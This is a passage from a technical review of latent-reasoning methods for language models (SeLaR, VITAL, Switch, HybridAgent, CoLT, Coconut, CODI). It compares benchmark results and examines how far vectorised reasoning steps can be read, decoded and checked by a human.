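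This gave slightly higher average single-attempt accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks than ordinary reinforcement learning on words, rising from 41.7% to 42.4% for a 1.5B Qwen model, from 53.1% to 53.6% for a 3B model and from 62.5% to 62.9% for a 7B model. With 32 attempts, the 7B model gained 1.6 points, almost entirely because it solved three more problems on a 40-problem set. When the 3B model was trained on mathematics and tested on science and code, it scored 55.4% using 338 tokens, compared with 53.9% using 412 tokens after word-only training.

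Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also tried a fixed rule on the untrained models, using a soft token whenever entropy exceeded 0.5. This scored more than three points below text on the 1.5B and 7B models and tied with it on the 3B model. SeLaR without its shift away from the top word scored below text too. Plain soft tokens seem to hurt performance at uncertain steps, where their supporters expect them to help.

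VITAL, from Zhou and colleagues, keeps the most important 20% of tokens in each reasoning step as text anchors and replaces each run of other tokens with one latent position. A separate model, LLMLingua-2, scores every token in the written chain for importance, based on training with GPT-4's selections of important tokens. VITAL ranks tokens within each step because ranking the whole chain at once left some steps with no words.

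A small network then learns to predict from the hidden state whether the next position should be a word. If not, the model uses its hidden state directly as the next input, as Coconut does. Each training stage converts one more step of the chain, and reinforcement learning follows. For the smaller models, correct answers receive a reward that is larger when they are short. In the Qwen3-1.7B experiments below, the reward depends only on correctness. The mathematics columns show averages over GSM8K, MATH and MATH-500, and lengths include latent steps.

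| Method | Maths accuracy | Maths length | ARC-C accuracy | ARC-C length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written chain, no RL | 46.7% | 235 | 57.6% | 542 |
| Token Assorted | 38.2% | 170 | 66.0% | 88 |
| HRPO | 39.4% | 546 | 53.7% | 464 |
| VITAL, no RL | 34.4% | 96 | 63.2% | 68 |
| VITAL, with RL | 43.9% | 105 | 71.6% | 70 |

VITAL's traces are the shortest, and with reinforcement learning its overall average is slightly above the written chain's. But that lead comes entirely from the science questions in ARC-C, and the written-chain model wasn't trained with reinforcement learning. Before reinforcement learning, VITAL also has lower accuracy than Token Assorted, so the table doesn't show how much the choice of anchors contributes.

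In an ablation on four arithmetic benchmarks, average accuracy was 65.4% when the most important tokens were kept as text, 64.1% with random tokens, 62.1% with the least important tokens and 62.0% for Coconut. Choosing tokens by importance helps, but keeping random ones already provides 2.1 of the 3.4 points gained over Coconut. Zhou and colleagues also found that keeping more than 20% of tokens generally raised accuracy but also made the traces longer.

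*Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Switch, a method in which the model writes one special token to enter latent mode and another to leave it, much as HybridAgent does. Training first marks high-entropy spans in written chains with these tokens, then gradually replaces the marked text with fed-back hidden states. Finally, reinforcement learning rewards correct answers and properly paired tokens, with a bonus when a correct answer used latent steps. The latent steps involve no random choice, so only the written tokens, including the two switching tokens, enter the training calculation.

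| Qwen3-8B | MATH-500 | Visible tokens | GSM8K | Visible tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written chain, no RL | 80.6% | 2,079 | 88.6% | 1,819 |
| Coconut | 46.6% | 10 | 76.1% | 10 |
| Switch, no RL | 66.7% | 1,433 | 80.2% | 1,249 |
| Switch, with RL | 79.3% | 1,721 | 89.2% | 1,608 |

Yang and colleagues emphasise Switch's large lead over Coconut and similar methods, but Switch generates more than a hundred times as much text as they do. It matches the accuracy of a written chain of thought with 12–17% fewer visible tokens, though only Switch was trained with reinforcement learning. The token counts omit latent steps, but this makes little difference because correct MATH-500 solutions that used latent mode averaged 7 latent steps and 1,197 visible tokens.

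It is unclear how much better the model became at using latent steps. Yang and colleagues report that reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 66.7% to 79.3% on problems where the model entered latent mode, but their appendix gives 67.8% for a run with the same 58% rate of latent use.

They also tested whether the latent steps affect the answer, using problems the model had solved in latent mode. Accuracy fell to 33.3% when they set the hidden states to zero, to 90.5% when they used random vectors of the same length instead, and to 81.0% when they skipped the latent steps. These percentages would fit a set of 21 problems, in which case the model got two wrong with random vectors and four wrong without the latent steps.

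Yang and colleagues conclude that the answer depends on the specific hidden state. The results fit better with the state making a modest contribution, since the model still solved about nine in ten problems when random vectors replaced it. Kshirsagar's chess model behaved similarly, tolerating noise but failing when given zeros.

### What each rule hides from a reader

In the opening of Jerry's problem, a high-entropy rule hides whether the model chose to work by girl or by game, but shows "8 × 2 = 16". A low-entropy rule shows "girl" and hides "16". Hiding the routine steps is better for a reader who wants to follow the model's decisions, because anyone can redo the multiplication, while reconstructing why a model took one approach over another takes guesswork. Someone checking for arithmetic slips might prefer the high-entropy rule.

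This contrast has limits, because entropy measures uncertainty and a model can make an important decision with little uncertainty. For example, if the prompt contains a hint and the model plans to copy it, the sentence stating that plan may have low entropy throughout. A rule like HyRea's first stage would then remove the sentence. The remaining text would still show the choices the model was uncertain about, but it could leave out a bad plan.

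Some uncertain steps are choices between approaches, but others are only choices of wording or formatting. Shi and colleagues found that the five most likely words had an average similarity of 0.12 in soft blocks and 0.19 in text blocks, which suggests that some of the alternatives in soft blocks differ in meaning. But Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found that the competing tokens in soft traces were often prepositions, punctuation or formatting. A high-entropy rule therefore probably hides many trivial choices along with a few that matter.

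The form of the hidden step also affects what a reader can recover. SwiReasoning, SeLaR and TARPO use soft tokens, so the program can save the list of words and weights. With SeLaR, a reader needs more than the most probable word, because the method's shift can give another word the most weight. If "girl" has a probability of 0.51, "game" 0.42 and "team" 0.07, the shifted weights are about 0.11, 0.76 and 0.13. A transcript of the most probable words would show "girl" where the model mostly received "game", and it would be least reliable at the forks. LaTER, VITAL and Switch feed back hidden states or projections of them, which have no such list.

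The visible text remains long except in VITAL. Traces from LaTER and Switch are around 99% words, and the reader can see where the latent steps were. The content of those few steps matters more than their number, especially in trained LaTER, where they appear in the place of a written plan. A reader would then see the model apply a method but not how it chose that method.

VITAL removes much more, and the text it leaves is mostly useful for checking arithmetic. In its GSM8K traces, Zhou and colleagues found a much larger share of numbers than in full chains, and fewer function words and punctuation marks. Jerry's working might shrink to "8, 2, 16", "4, 8, 32", "32, 48" and "48, 96", with a vector in each gap. A reader can easily guess the multiplications, but nothing in the trace shows that the 4 is hours of practice for each game, so the reader would have to go back to the question to see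 whether the model interpreted the question correctly. Dropping a short, common word such as "not", "unless" or "per" can also change the meaning of a step.

None of these rules was designed around what a reader needs. The fixed rules are based on accuracy and token counts, TARPO rewards correct answers, and Switch rewards latent steps in correct solutions. When Yang and colleagues continued Switch's training, the model began entering latent mode on every problem, about 13 times each, and its average reward fell, so they used an earlier checkpoint.

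Yang and colleagues say that the text outside the latent blocks keeps the trajectory interpretable, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a few anchors may be less transparent than a full chain. Neither group had people read the traces. A direct comparison would be easy to run. Researchers could hide an equal number of tokens in the same written chains, choosing them by high entropy, low entropy, low importance or at random, and ask readers to name the method and find a planted mistake.

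## Agents that reason in vectors and act through text

Most of the systems so far answer a question in a single turn. An agent instead reasons, calls a tool such as a search engine or a Python interpreter, reads the result and reasons again. Tool calls have to be in text, because a search engine can't accept a hidden state, but the reasoning between calls doesn't have to be. In HybridAgent (October 2026), Zou and colleagues keep tool calls and a few key steps in words and move much of the rest into vectors. They claim that a person can still read those vectors by looking up the word nearest to each one.

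### Moving between text and vectors

HybridAgent is built on Qwen3 base models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. In text mode it works like any language model. It enters latent mode by sampling a special opening token, after which a small adapter called HybridLink converts each hidden state into the next input:

$$\mathcal{R}(h) = h + B\,\sigma(A h)$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state, $A$ and $B$ are learned matrices, and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function. The first term passes the hidden state through unchanged, so HybridLink only has to learn how a hidden state differs from a usable input. Zou and colleagues also trained a 14B model that fed back the unaltered hidden state, as Coconut does. It scored 71.4% on MATH-500, compared with 88.2% with HybridLink.

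The model samples nothing in latent mode, so it can't write a closing token. Instead, the program compares each HybridLink vector with the embedding of every token $v$ in the vocabulary $\mathcal{V}$, and ends the span when the closing token is the nearest:

$$\arg\max_{v \in \mathcal{V}} \cos\big(\mathcal{R}(h_t), \text{Emb}(v)\big) = v_{\text{close}}$$

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If the vector has a cosine of 0.7 with the closing token and 0.6 with "so", the span ends. If the figures are reversed, the span continues, and the next input is the vector itself, not the word "so". The program also keeps every span between 16 and 256 steps long.

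### Training each vector on a word

The training data consists of 54,000 written traces of tool use. Zou and colleagues split each trace into steps and have language models label each step as latent or text, keeping tool calls and important decisions in text. They also measure the base model's entropy on each step and favour latent mode for predictable ones. Another language model then reads the trace with the latent steps hidden and restores any that a reader would need to follow the decisions. Unlike the switching rules in the previous section, this method checks whether a reader could follow the text, although a language model does the checking.

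The words of the hidden steps stay in the data as targets. With the rest of the model frozen, HybridLink learns to turn each hidden state into the embedding of the word $y$ that came next in the original trace:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{link}} = \lambda_{\cos}\big(1 - \cos(\mathcal{R}(h), \text{Emb}(y))\big) + \lambda_{\text{mse}}\,\|\mathcal{R}(h) - \text{Emb}(y)\|_2^2$$

The two weights are 1.0 and 0.2. Each vector has exactly one token as its target, so the compression rate is 1.

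When several words could come next, the vector with the smallest expected squared distance to their embeddings is the average of those embeddings, weighted by probability, which is a soft token. The cosine term favours a similar direction. HybridLink therefore learns to produce something close to a soft token without computing the probabilities. Because it mostly uses latent mode for predictable steps, the average should usually lie close to a single word's embedding.

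In this first stage, the model still receives the true word embeddings as input. In use it receives its own vectors, and small errors can build up over a long span. The next stage therefore runs each example through the model twice. The first pass uses the original words, and HybridLink predicts a vector for each latent position. The second pass puts those predictions in place of the word embeddings and trains the whole model, with the usual next-token loss on the text and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{link}}$ on the latent positions:

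$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{HybridSFT}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{link}}$$

Suppose a latent span replaces the words "two girls play". In the first pass, HybridLink predicts a vector for "girls" after the model reads "two", and a vector for "play" after it reads "girls". The second pass uses both predictions as inputs. But the prediction for "play" came from the real word "girls", not from the predicted vector, so the model is never trained on long runs of vectors that each depend on the previous one. Cheng and Van Durme's second training stage does include such runs. HybridLink's two-pass method still raised the 14B model's MATH-500 score from 73.8% to 84.2%, about level with the 83.8% of a model trained on the same traces in text.

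### Reinforcement learning with recorded vectors

As with Switch, the latent steps involve no random choice, so only the sampled tokens have probabilities for training to adjust. If $p_t$ is the probability that the model gave to the token it sampled at position $t$, given everything before it, the probability of a whole trace $\tau$ is a product over the set $\mathcal{T}$ of sampled text positions:

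$$P(\tau) = \prod_{t \in \mathcal{T}} p_t$$

If a trace has twenty latent steps and three sampled tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, its probability is the product of those three numbers, 0.36. The latent steps affect it only by changing the token probabilities.

Updating the model requires computing how likely the same tokens are under the new parameters. Zou and colleagues record every latent vector during the attempt, then replay the trace with those vectors as fixed inputs. If the first token's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.6, its ratio is 1.2, and the usual GRPO update applies. HybridLink stays frozen throughout. This training can directly reward the choice to enter latent mode, because the opening token is sampled, but not a better vector or a better moment to leave. Both can still change as the rest of the model changes.

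The program makes eight updates from each batch of attempts. After the first update, the model would no longer produce exactly the vectors it is replaying. The proof that replay gives the right gradient holds only for the parameters that generated the attempts, so the later updates are approximations.

The reward is based on correctness and format, with a bonus of 0.1 for using both Python and search in one trace. It has no term for latent steps, but the 14B model did more of its generation in latent mode as training went on.

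### Accuracy

Zou and colleagues test the 8B and 14B models on 11 benchmarks and the 4B model on four of them. The table compares HybridAgent with the same base models trained with ARPO, a reinforcement learning method for tool use, to reason in text. MuSiQue requires combining facts from several passages, WebWalker and SealQA require web search, and Humanity's Last Exam contains expert-level academic questions.

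| Benchmark | Text, 8B | HybridAgent, 8B | Text, 14B | HybridAgent, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 37.1% | 39.2% | 42.1% | 43.3% |
| MATH-500 | 82.8% | 84.6% | 87.0% | 88.2% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 46.5% | 48.0% | 54.0% | 55.1% |
| MuSiQue | 28.5% | 32.0% | 31.5% | 34.5% |
| WebWalker | 32.0% | 42.5% | 40.5% | 49.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 8.8% | 14.4% | 10.0% | 16.0% |
| SealQA, hard set | 26.0% | 35.8% | 22.8% | 37.8% |

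The headline gain of 10.4% in *Hybrid Reasoning Agents* appears to be relative, like the paper's other percentages, not in percentage points. On the six mathematics and knowledge benchmarks, HybridAgent leads ARPO by an average of 1.9 points at 8B and 1.7 at 14B. Its leads on web search are much larger.

Some of that could come from the tool bonus. Without it, the 8B model's score on GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks, falls from 43.7% to 38.8%, the same as ARPO's. Zou and colleagues say that the text agents had the same training data and base models, but don't say whether they had the same bonus. The bonus can't explain everything, since removing it on WebWalker lowers the score by only 1.5 points, out of a 10.5-point lead.

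### Where the saving comes from

Zou and colleagues report 35.5% to 54.7% fewer tokens, counting latent steps, and 1.8 to 2.6 times faster inference. The 8B text agent takes about 2,300 steps per question, while HybridAgent takes about 1,100 text and latent steps combined.

Latent mode can't produce this reduction by compression, because each latent step was trained to stand for one token. If HybridAgent wrote every latent step as text, its traces would still be about 1,100 tokens long. The other 1,200 tokens are reasoning that it doesn't do at all, either as latent steps or as text. The training data doesn't explain this, since removing the latent markers from a training trace restores the original text exactly. Perhaps the latent spans skip words that text would need, or reinforcement learning favoured shorter traces. The experiment that blocks latent mode, described below, could have helped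 explain the reduction, but its results include only accuracy, not trace length.

The saving also varies a lot between tasks. On 560 mathematics problems, the 8B model averages 302 text tokens and 170 latent steps, a total 21% below the text agent's 596 tokens. At 14B the total is 467 steps against 497, a cut of only 6%, so the larger savings must come from other tasks.

A latent step doesn't take much less compute than generating a word. It needs a full pass through the network, and checking the exit condition requires comparing the vector with the whole vocabulary, which takes about as much work as the output layer it replaces. Zou and colleagues count a full pass for each latent step in their compute estimates, but seem to leave out this comparison. They estimate that the 4B model's text counterpart takes 3.7 times as much compute to run. If every step took the same compute, 35.5% fewer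 steps would explain a ratio of only about 1.6, so the 3.7 and 35.5% figures probably come from different sets of questions.

### Four vectors for a whole turn

An agent can save far more if its vectors don't have to follow the words one by one. In *Adaptive Latent Agentic Reasoning*, Jung, Shi and colleagues (2026) let the model choose at the start of each turn between a written chain of thought and a block of just four vectors. The tool call that follows is always in text.

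To train the vectors, Jung and colleagues first collect successful runs in which the model reasons in words. They then replace the reasoning in each turn with four latent positions and train the model to produce the same tool call or answer as before. The loss covers only that action and the token that selects the mode, so the vectors are not trained to match the original words.

Reinforcement learning then adjusts how often the model uses vectors. If $f$ is the fraction of turns that use them, the main part of the reward is $1 + 0.3f$ for a correct answer and $-0.3f$ for a wrong one. When three turns out of four use vectors, this part is 1.225 for a correct answer and −0.225 for a wrong one, compared with 1 and 0 for a run entirely in words. Replacing words with vectors therefore increases the reward only if the model still answers correctly.

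Jung and colleagues report up to 43.6% fewer generated tokens on search tasks and 84.6% fewer on tool use, with comparable or better accuracy. In each turn that uses a latent block, the saving comes from that block, which takes four steps however long the written reasoning would have been.

The drawback is that these four vectors are hard to interpret, because training does not push them to stay near the embedding of any word. Coconut's vectors are similarly unconstrained, and *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) found that they start out among the word embeddings but end up far from them once the model has used them to reason. One could always look up the word nearest to such a vector, but there would be little reason to think that word conveys what the vector represents.

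### Looking up the nearest word

HybridAgent's vectors lie near words. For each latent step, the program prints the token whose embedding is nearest to the vector, using the same lookup that decides when a span ends. Zou and colleagues call the result pseudo-text and measure it in two ways on 200 questions from mathematics, search and general assistant tasks.

The first measure, readability, is the average cosine between each of the $L$ vectors $z_t$ in a span and its nearest word:

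$$\text{Read} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L} \max_{v} \cos\big(z_t, \text{Emb}(v)\big)$$

A span counts as readable if it scores above the average for random vectors. In thousands of dimensions, a random vector is nearly at right angles to every word, so this threshold should be a cosine below 0.1. HybridAgent's vectors probably score far above it. In a separate test on MATH-500, with each vector and its nearest word scaled to the same length, the average distance between them was 0.2 times that length, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.98.

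This closeness is largely a result of HybridLink's training loss. The loss includes the cosine between each vector and the original word, and the cosine with the nearest word can't be lower than that, so training on the loss raises the readability score almost by definition. The score also doesn't measure whether the words make sense together, so a random list of exact word embeddings would score a perfect 1. The vectors also stay close to words after reinforcement learning, which is somewhat more informative because that stage doesn't include this loss.

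The second measure, context specificity, is how much better a span of pseudo-text fits its own question than other questions from the same task. The overlap between a span and a question is the number of content words they share, divided by the number of distinct content words in the two combined. The score is the span's overlap with its own question divided by its average overlap with the other questions. Suppose a span about Jerry has the content words "girl", "games" and "hours", all of which appear among the question's 20 content words. The overlap is 3/20, or 0.15. If each of the other questions also has 20 content words but shares only "hours" with the span, the average overlap is 1/22, and the score is 3.3.

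A score above 1 suggests that the span is about the right question. But a span that repeats the question would score very well, and HybridAgent's instructions list restating as a use of latent mode. A span that correctly works out an intermediate result in new words could score zero. Spans with no content words are left out, and spans that score zero can't appear on the logarithmic plot, so the plot looks somewhat better than it would with the full set.

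Like the top word of a soft token, the nearest word captures only part of what a vector holds. *Prompt Waywardness* (2021) proves that infinitely many vectors generally share the same nearest word, and finds that vectors with the same nearest word can make a model perform different tasks. It studied trained prompts, whose vectors were free to vary in this way. HybridAgent's vectors are tied much more closely to words, but the nearest word still doesn't show any small differences that remain.

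### Whether the pseudo-text drives the next action

The printed examples are mostly fluent, and some of them match what the agent does next. One question is about the field of work of the person who discovered how the peak of emitted light changes with temperature. After a search, the model already has the answer, according to the visible text. The next latent span reads "Let me verify this through another search query", and the agent then searches for "Wilhelm Wien field of work", which would look odd without the pseudo-text.

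In the same trace, Wien's displacement law appears incorrectly in latent spans as "William's distance law", and one span includes the phrase "the key is to the's distance law". The search query still gives Wien's first name correctly. The model could have copied it from the search results, so a wrong word in the pseudo-text doesn't always lead to a wrong action.

In another example, the agent works out how many cups of honey to remove from a gallon before the rest weighs less than a gallon of mayonnaise. A latent span reads as a full calculation ending in 5.74648, and the visible text then repeats that result. The model is unlikely to have recalculated the number to five decimal places in a single step, so it probably copied it from the vectors. But the Python code that follows starts again from the densities, which the visible text had already given, so the tool call would presumably have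 been the same if the latent calculation had been wrong.

Zou and colleagues provide evidence beyond hand-picked examples by changing the latent vectors on MATH-500 and measuring accuracy.

| What the model receives in latent mode | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Its own vectors | 84.6% | 88.2% |
| The nearest word to each vector | 82.6% | 87.2% |
| Its own vectors, shuffled within each span | 73.2% | 76.4% |
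| Vectors from another problem | 44.8% | 48.6% |
| No latent mode, text only | 80.4% | 78.8% |

The second row is the best evidence for the pseudo-text. Feeding back the nearest words instead of the vectors lowers the score by only one or two points, so the words alone carry nearly everything the model needs to solve these problems. This suggests that the vectors add little that words couldn't. Using vectors from another problem lowers the score much more than removing the latent mode, which shows that the model relies on what the vectors contain and can be misled by it, as it can by text.

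These experiments measure only the final answer in mathematics, so they don't show whether a particular statement in the pseudo-text led to a particular search or piece of code. Zou and colleagues report no test that edits the pseudo-text and checks the next tool call. HybridAgent is unusually well suited to such a test because its vectors are so close to words that an experimenter could swap in the embedding of a different name or number. The original name or number would have to appear only in the latent span. Otherwise, the model could copy it from the question or the search results.

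## Testing whether compressed spans can be decoded

HybridAgent's training keeps its vectors close to words, so printing the nearest word is a reasonable way to read them. Most latent vectors have no such constraint, and a fluent printout of one could be wrong or irrelevant. Suppose someone decodes a vector in Jerry's problem as "8 × 4 = 32". What they can conclude depends on three questions:

1. Does the decoder recover the right text? The model's solution should contain this step.
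2. Does the model need the vector? If it still answers 96 without it, the step may have played no part.
3. Does changing the vector change the answer as the decoded text predicts? If an edited vector decodes as "8 × 3 = 24", the answer should become 80.

Most published work is about recovering text. That doesn't settle the other two questions, because a model can store information it never uses. *When Steering Fails in Latent Reasoning* (2026) found that task labels stayed decodable from latent steps, but that steering the model at those steps barely affected the text it wrote afterward.

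### Methods for reading a vector

Vocabulary projection is the simplest method and needs no training. It lists the words that the model's output layer would assign to a vector. Dilgren and Wiegreffe give an example from a GPT-2 model trained with Coconut. The problem asks for the total time Carmen spends solving 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. The list at the first latent position includes 3 and 10, and the next list has 30 at the top. Later lists include 5 and 8, then 40, and finally the answer, 70.

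A projection shows single tokens, so it handles long numbers and decimals badly. It also rarely shows the operators in these models, so a reader who sees 3, 10 and 30 has to guess that the model multiplied. When training fails, the projection may show nothing useful. *Soft Teacher Forcing* (2026) describes a Coconut model that scored below a model with no chain of thought. Its vectors projected to little except "####", the marker before the final answer in GSM8K solutions.

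A linear map is one matrix trained to turn latent vectors into something more familiar. Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, run a model on the same problem with latent steps and with written ones. They average the latent vectors that roughly line up with written step $t$ to get $\bar{z}_t$, and take the hidden state $c_t$ at the end of the written step as the target. The map $f$ learns to minimise

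$$\mathcal{L} = 1 - \cos\big(f(\bar{z}_t),\, c_t\big)$$

The map raises cosine similarity by 0.61 over the unmapped vectors. Chang, Bai and colleagues say that the map reconstructs textual reasoning steps, but its output is another vector that still needs decoding into text.

A high cosine can also come from a map that has learned little about individual steps. If the targets for two different steps are (10, 1) and (10, −1), a map that always outputs (10, 0) gets a cosine of 0.995 with both but doesn't distinguish them. Hidden states often share a large common component like this, so a fixed average vector would be a better baseline than the unmapped vectors. Testing the map on new problems would also help, because the training pairs come from 1,000 problems, a square map for an 8B model has about 17 million weights, and the paper describes no held-out set for this test.

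The third method trains a decoder to write text. Heima, a multimodal system inspired by Coconut, replaces each stage of reasoning with a single "thinking token", according to *Stop Overthinking* (2025). Liu and colleagues add that Heima's decoder receives an explanatory prompt to help it interpret the compressed reasoning. *Think in Latent, Explain in Language* (2026) instead trains an image-reasoning model to explain its own latent steps, using a loss on written reasoning that depends on those steps.

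### Putting the decoded text back into the trace

*CoLT* (Zhu and Sui, 2026) uses a trained decoder while the model is still reasoning. When the main model, a 1B Llama, reaches a new step, it writes one special token instead of an equation. A small decoder with a single transformer layer turns the hidden state at that token into the equation, for example "25/5=5". The equation replaces the special token, and the main model continues from it. During training, errors in the decoded equation also update the main model, so it learns to encode the whole equation in one hidden state.

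On GSM8K, the model reaches 45.3% accuracy with an average length of 7.7, compared with 49.4% and 25.6 tokens for written equations. This length includes two passes of the main model per step, one to produce the special token and one to read the decoded text, but not the small decoder's passes. Reinforcement learning raises accuracy to 48.9% at the same length.

The results are much worse on the competition problems in MATH, where the solutions don't divide neatly into equations. Zhu and Sui cut the solutions into chunks of four tokens and trained a 1.5B DeepSeek model to unpack each chunk. The model scored 6.5%, or 8.0% after reinforcement learning, compared with 23.5% for a written chain of thought. Zhu and Sui suggest that adjacent tokens in MATH often don't form a meaningful step.

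When CoLT works, there is good reason to consider its written reasoning faithful. The decoder replaces the special token with text, so the token can affect later steps only through that text. If the decoder wrote 36 instead of 32, the main model would have to continue from the same 36 that the reader sees. How the model arrived at an equation remains hidden, but that is also true when a model writes the equation itself.

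### Checking that the decoder isn't solving the problem itself

A decoder that sees the question might work out the missing step without using the latent vector. This problem applies to the VQ-VAE decoder in *Token Assorted*, to Heima if its explanatory prompt includes the question, and to any model that explains its own latent steps while it can still attend to the question.

One control is to train a second decoder of the same kind that receives the question but no vectors. If the full decoder recovers 85% of steps and the control recovers 80%, the vectors account for only five percentage points. The wrong-codes test suggested for *Token Assorted* would also work here, using vectors from a different problem.

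In Coconut, the model makes no random choices in latent mode, so the question determines every latent vector. A sufficiently capable decoder could therefore work out any information in the vectors from the question alone. The best evidence that a decoder reads the vectors comes from problems where the model makes a mistake. If the model miscalculates 8 × 4 as 36, a decoder that solves the problem itself will probably print 32, while one that reads the vector should print 36.

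Vocabulary projection and CoLT's decoder never receive the question, so they can't guess from it. Their output can still be wrong, and a person who knows the question can guess from it when choosing which projected numbers belong together.

### Whether Coconut and CODI need their latent steps

Dilgren and Wiegreffe (April 2026) trained GPT-2 Small and Llama-3.2-1B with Coconut and with CODI, using six latent steps each time. They used the logic puzzles ProntoQA and ProsQA, and GSM8k-Aug, a set of arithmetic problems whose written solutions consist of equations. CODI teaches a model to reason both in words and in latent steps, and pulls a key hidden state in the latent version towards its counterpart in the written version.

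Dilgren and Wiegreffe first stopped the models early and made them answer after zero to five latent steps. On the logic puzzles, the answers rarely changed. In the worst case, the answer settled after 4% of the latent steps on average, or about a quarter of one step, while models that reasoned in words needed between 47% and 98% of theirs. Replacing each latent vector with the average vector for its position changed accuracy on these puzzles by at most 0.2 points.

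The Coconut version of GPT-2 scored 98.0% on ProsQA, while a model trained to answer directly scored 76.0%. To find out why, researchers trained a single GPT-2 model to answer in three ways: directly, after latent steps, and after a written chain of thought. It scored 94.2% both directly and with latent steps, and 88.2% with a written chain. Coconut's advantage seems to come from training on worked solutions, which the original direct-answer model's training data lacked.

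A model can solve ProntoQA by counting rather than by logic, because the correct category at each fork is always the one with more onward links, which the prompt also mentions more often. On ProsQA, Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that the leading candidate at the first latent step is already the model's final answer, whereas Hao and colleagues had interpreted the probabilities at the latent steps as a search over several paths.

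The latent steps do matter in arithmetic. The table shows accuracy on GSM8k-Aug, with the column for averaged vectors calculated from the reported drops.

| Model | Trained to answer directly | Six latent steps | Averaged vectors | Share of latent steps before the answer settles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Coconut | 16.8% | 33.1% | 7.1% | 69.0% |
| GPT-2, CODI | 16.8% | 42.2% | 10.7% | 53.6% |
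| Llama 1B, Coconut | 30.1% | 35.7% | 29.9% | 22.5% |
| Llama 1B, CODI | 30.1% | 56.0% | 31.0% | 37.7% |

With averaged vectors, both Llama models score about the same as a model that answers directly, so their whole advantage depends on vectors computed for the specific question. The GPT-2 models fall well below that level, probably because the averaged vectors also disrupt the answer, in which case lost reasoning doesn't account for the whole drop.

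A model's need for its latent steps also depends on whether training gave it an alternative, since a model trained only in latent mode can come to depend on steps it could have learned to do without. Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained four models to answer GSM8k-Aug problems directly, with latent steps, or with a written chain. With latent steps, CODI on GPT-2 scored 5.9 points higher than it did answering directly, CODI on Llama scored 2.4 points lower, and the two Coconut models scored within a point of their direct-answer scores. All four models scored higher with written chains than with latent steps, by 3.5 to 29.3 points.

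### Finding the reference steps in the vectors

Dilgren and Wiegreffe then looked for the steps of known solutions in the vocabulary projections for 1,194 arithmetic problems. Their search works backwards from the final answer. For Carmen's problem, it checks that 70 is among the top ten tokens at the answer position, then looks for 30 and 40 among the top ten at earlier positions, then for the numbers that produce each of those. They counted a solution as found only if the search found every step.

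For the GPT-2 Coconut model, the search found the complete reference solution for 54% of the problems the model answered correctly. Accepting other valid solutions raised this to 65%, and letting the search take starting numbers from the question raised it to 93%. The other three models seem to store results but not the numbers used to calculate them. The search found complete solutions for 65–71% of their correct answers when it could use numbers from the question, but only 8–17% when it couldn't.

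The higher figures are easier to reach than they look, because when the starting numbers can come from the question, only the intermediate results have to appear in the projections. A two-step problem has one such result and a one-step problem has none. The success rate falls as problems get longer, from 99% at two steps to 38% at five for Coconut on GPT-2, and from 85% to 20% for CODI.

As a baseline, Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched each problem's top ten tokens for five solutions to other problems with the same number of steps. They found at least one only 2–8% of the time, which shows that the top ten tokens don't contain just any set of numbers. But this baseline is easy to beat because the numbers come from unrelated questions, and the search as described immediately rejects a solution if its final answer isn't among the top ten. A harder test would search for incorrect calculations that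 use the question's own numbers. For Carmen, these could be 10 × 8 = 80 and 5 × 3 = 15 at the latent positions.

The search also found a correct solution in 24–36% of the problems that the models got wrong. One problem asks how much money Bailey started with if she receives $5 a week for 8 weeks and ends up with $100. The projections include both 40 and the correct answer, 60, but 140 ranks higher, and the model answers 140, apparently because it added the 40 instead of subtracting it. A reader who already knew the solution could find it in this trace even though the model didn't follow it.

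### Proposing a step and testing it with altered questions

There is usually no reference solution to look for, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe developed a method that proposes steps from the projections and tests them. It takes the highest-ranked whole number at a latent position as the result of a step. It then lists the calculations that produce that number from numbers in the question, earlier results and the projections at an earlier position. To test a candidate calculation, it changes one number in the question, runs the model again and checks whether the projected result changes as that calculation implies.

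In one problem, Ali has 22 medals and Izzy has 5 fewer. Together they have a tenth of all the medals given out, and the task is to find the total. CODI on Llama correctly answers 390. At the third latent position, the highest-ranked number is 17, which could be the result of either 22 − 5 or 5 + 22 − 10. The table compares these two calculations.

| Change to the question | 5 + 22 − 10 predicts | 22 − 5 predicts | Number at the third position |
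|---|---|---|---|
| 22 becomes 23 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 5 becomes 6 | 18 | 16 | 16 |
| 10 becomes 20 | 7 | 17 | 17 |
| 22 becomes 21 | 16 | 16 | 16 |

The method tests each candidate three times. The wrong candidate passed only the first test, while 22 − 5 passed all three. The method then finds 22 + 17 = 39 at the fifth position and 39 × 10 = 390 at the answer.

The altered runs also provide evidence that the decoded numbers aren't guesses based on the question. When Izzy has 6 fewer medals, the sum should be 38 and the answer 380, but the highest-ranked number at the fifth position is 40 and the model answers 400. Someone working from the question would have written 38, so the projection shows the model's own mistake. When Ali has 21 medals, the fifth position correctly shows 37, but the model answers 367 instead of 370. The projection can't show that mistake because it happens after the latent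 steps.

The order of the decoded steps is less certain. In the original run, 39 is the highest-ranked number at the second position, before 17 appears at the third. The method ignores 39 there because the numbers available at that position can't produce it. The model may have added the medals while it was still processing the question. If so, "22 − 5 = 17, 22 + 17 = 39" is correct arithmetic but doesn't show the order in which the model did the calculation.

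Dilgren and Wiegreffe applied the method to 460 problems, about a third of the test set, because it needs numbers that are all different and each fit in one token. For Coconut on GPT-2, they found a solution for 93% of correct answers when each step had to pass one of three tests, 84% with two and 67% with all three. Only requiring all three reliably excludes steps like 5 + 22 − 10. The rates for incorrect answers were up to 62 percentage points lower. Moving from GPT-2 to Llama made little difference for CODI but lowered Coconut's rate by up to 49 points.

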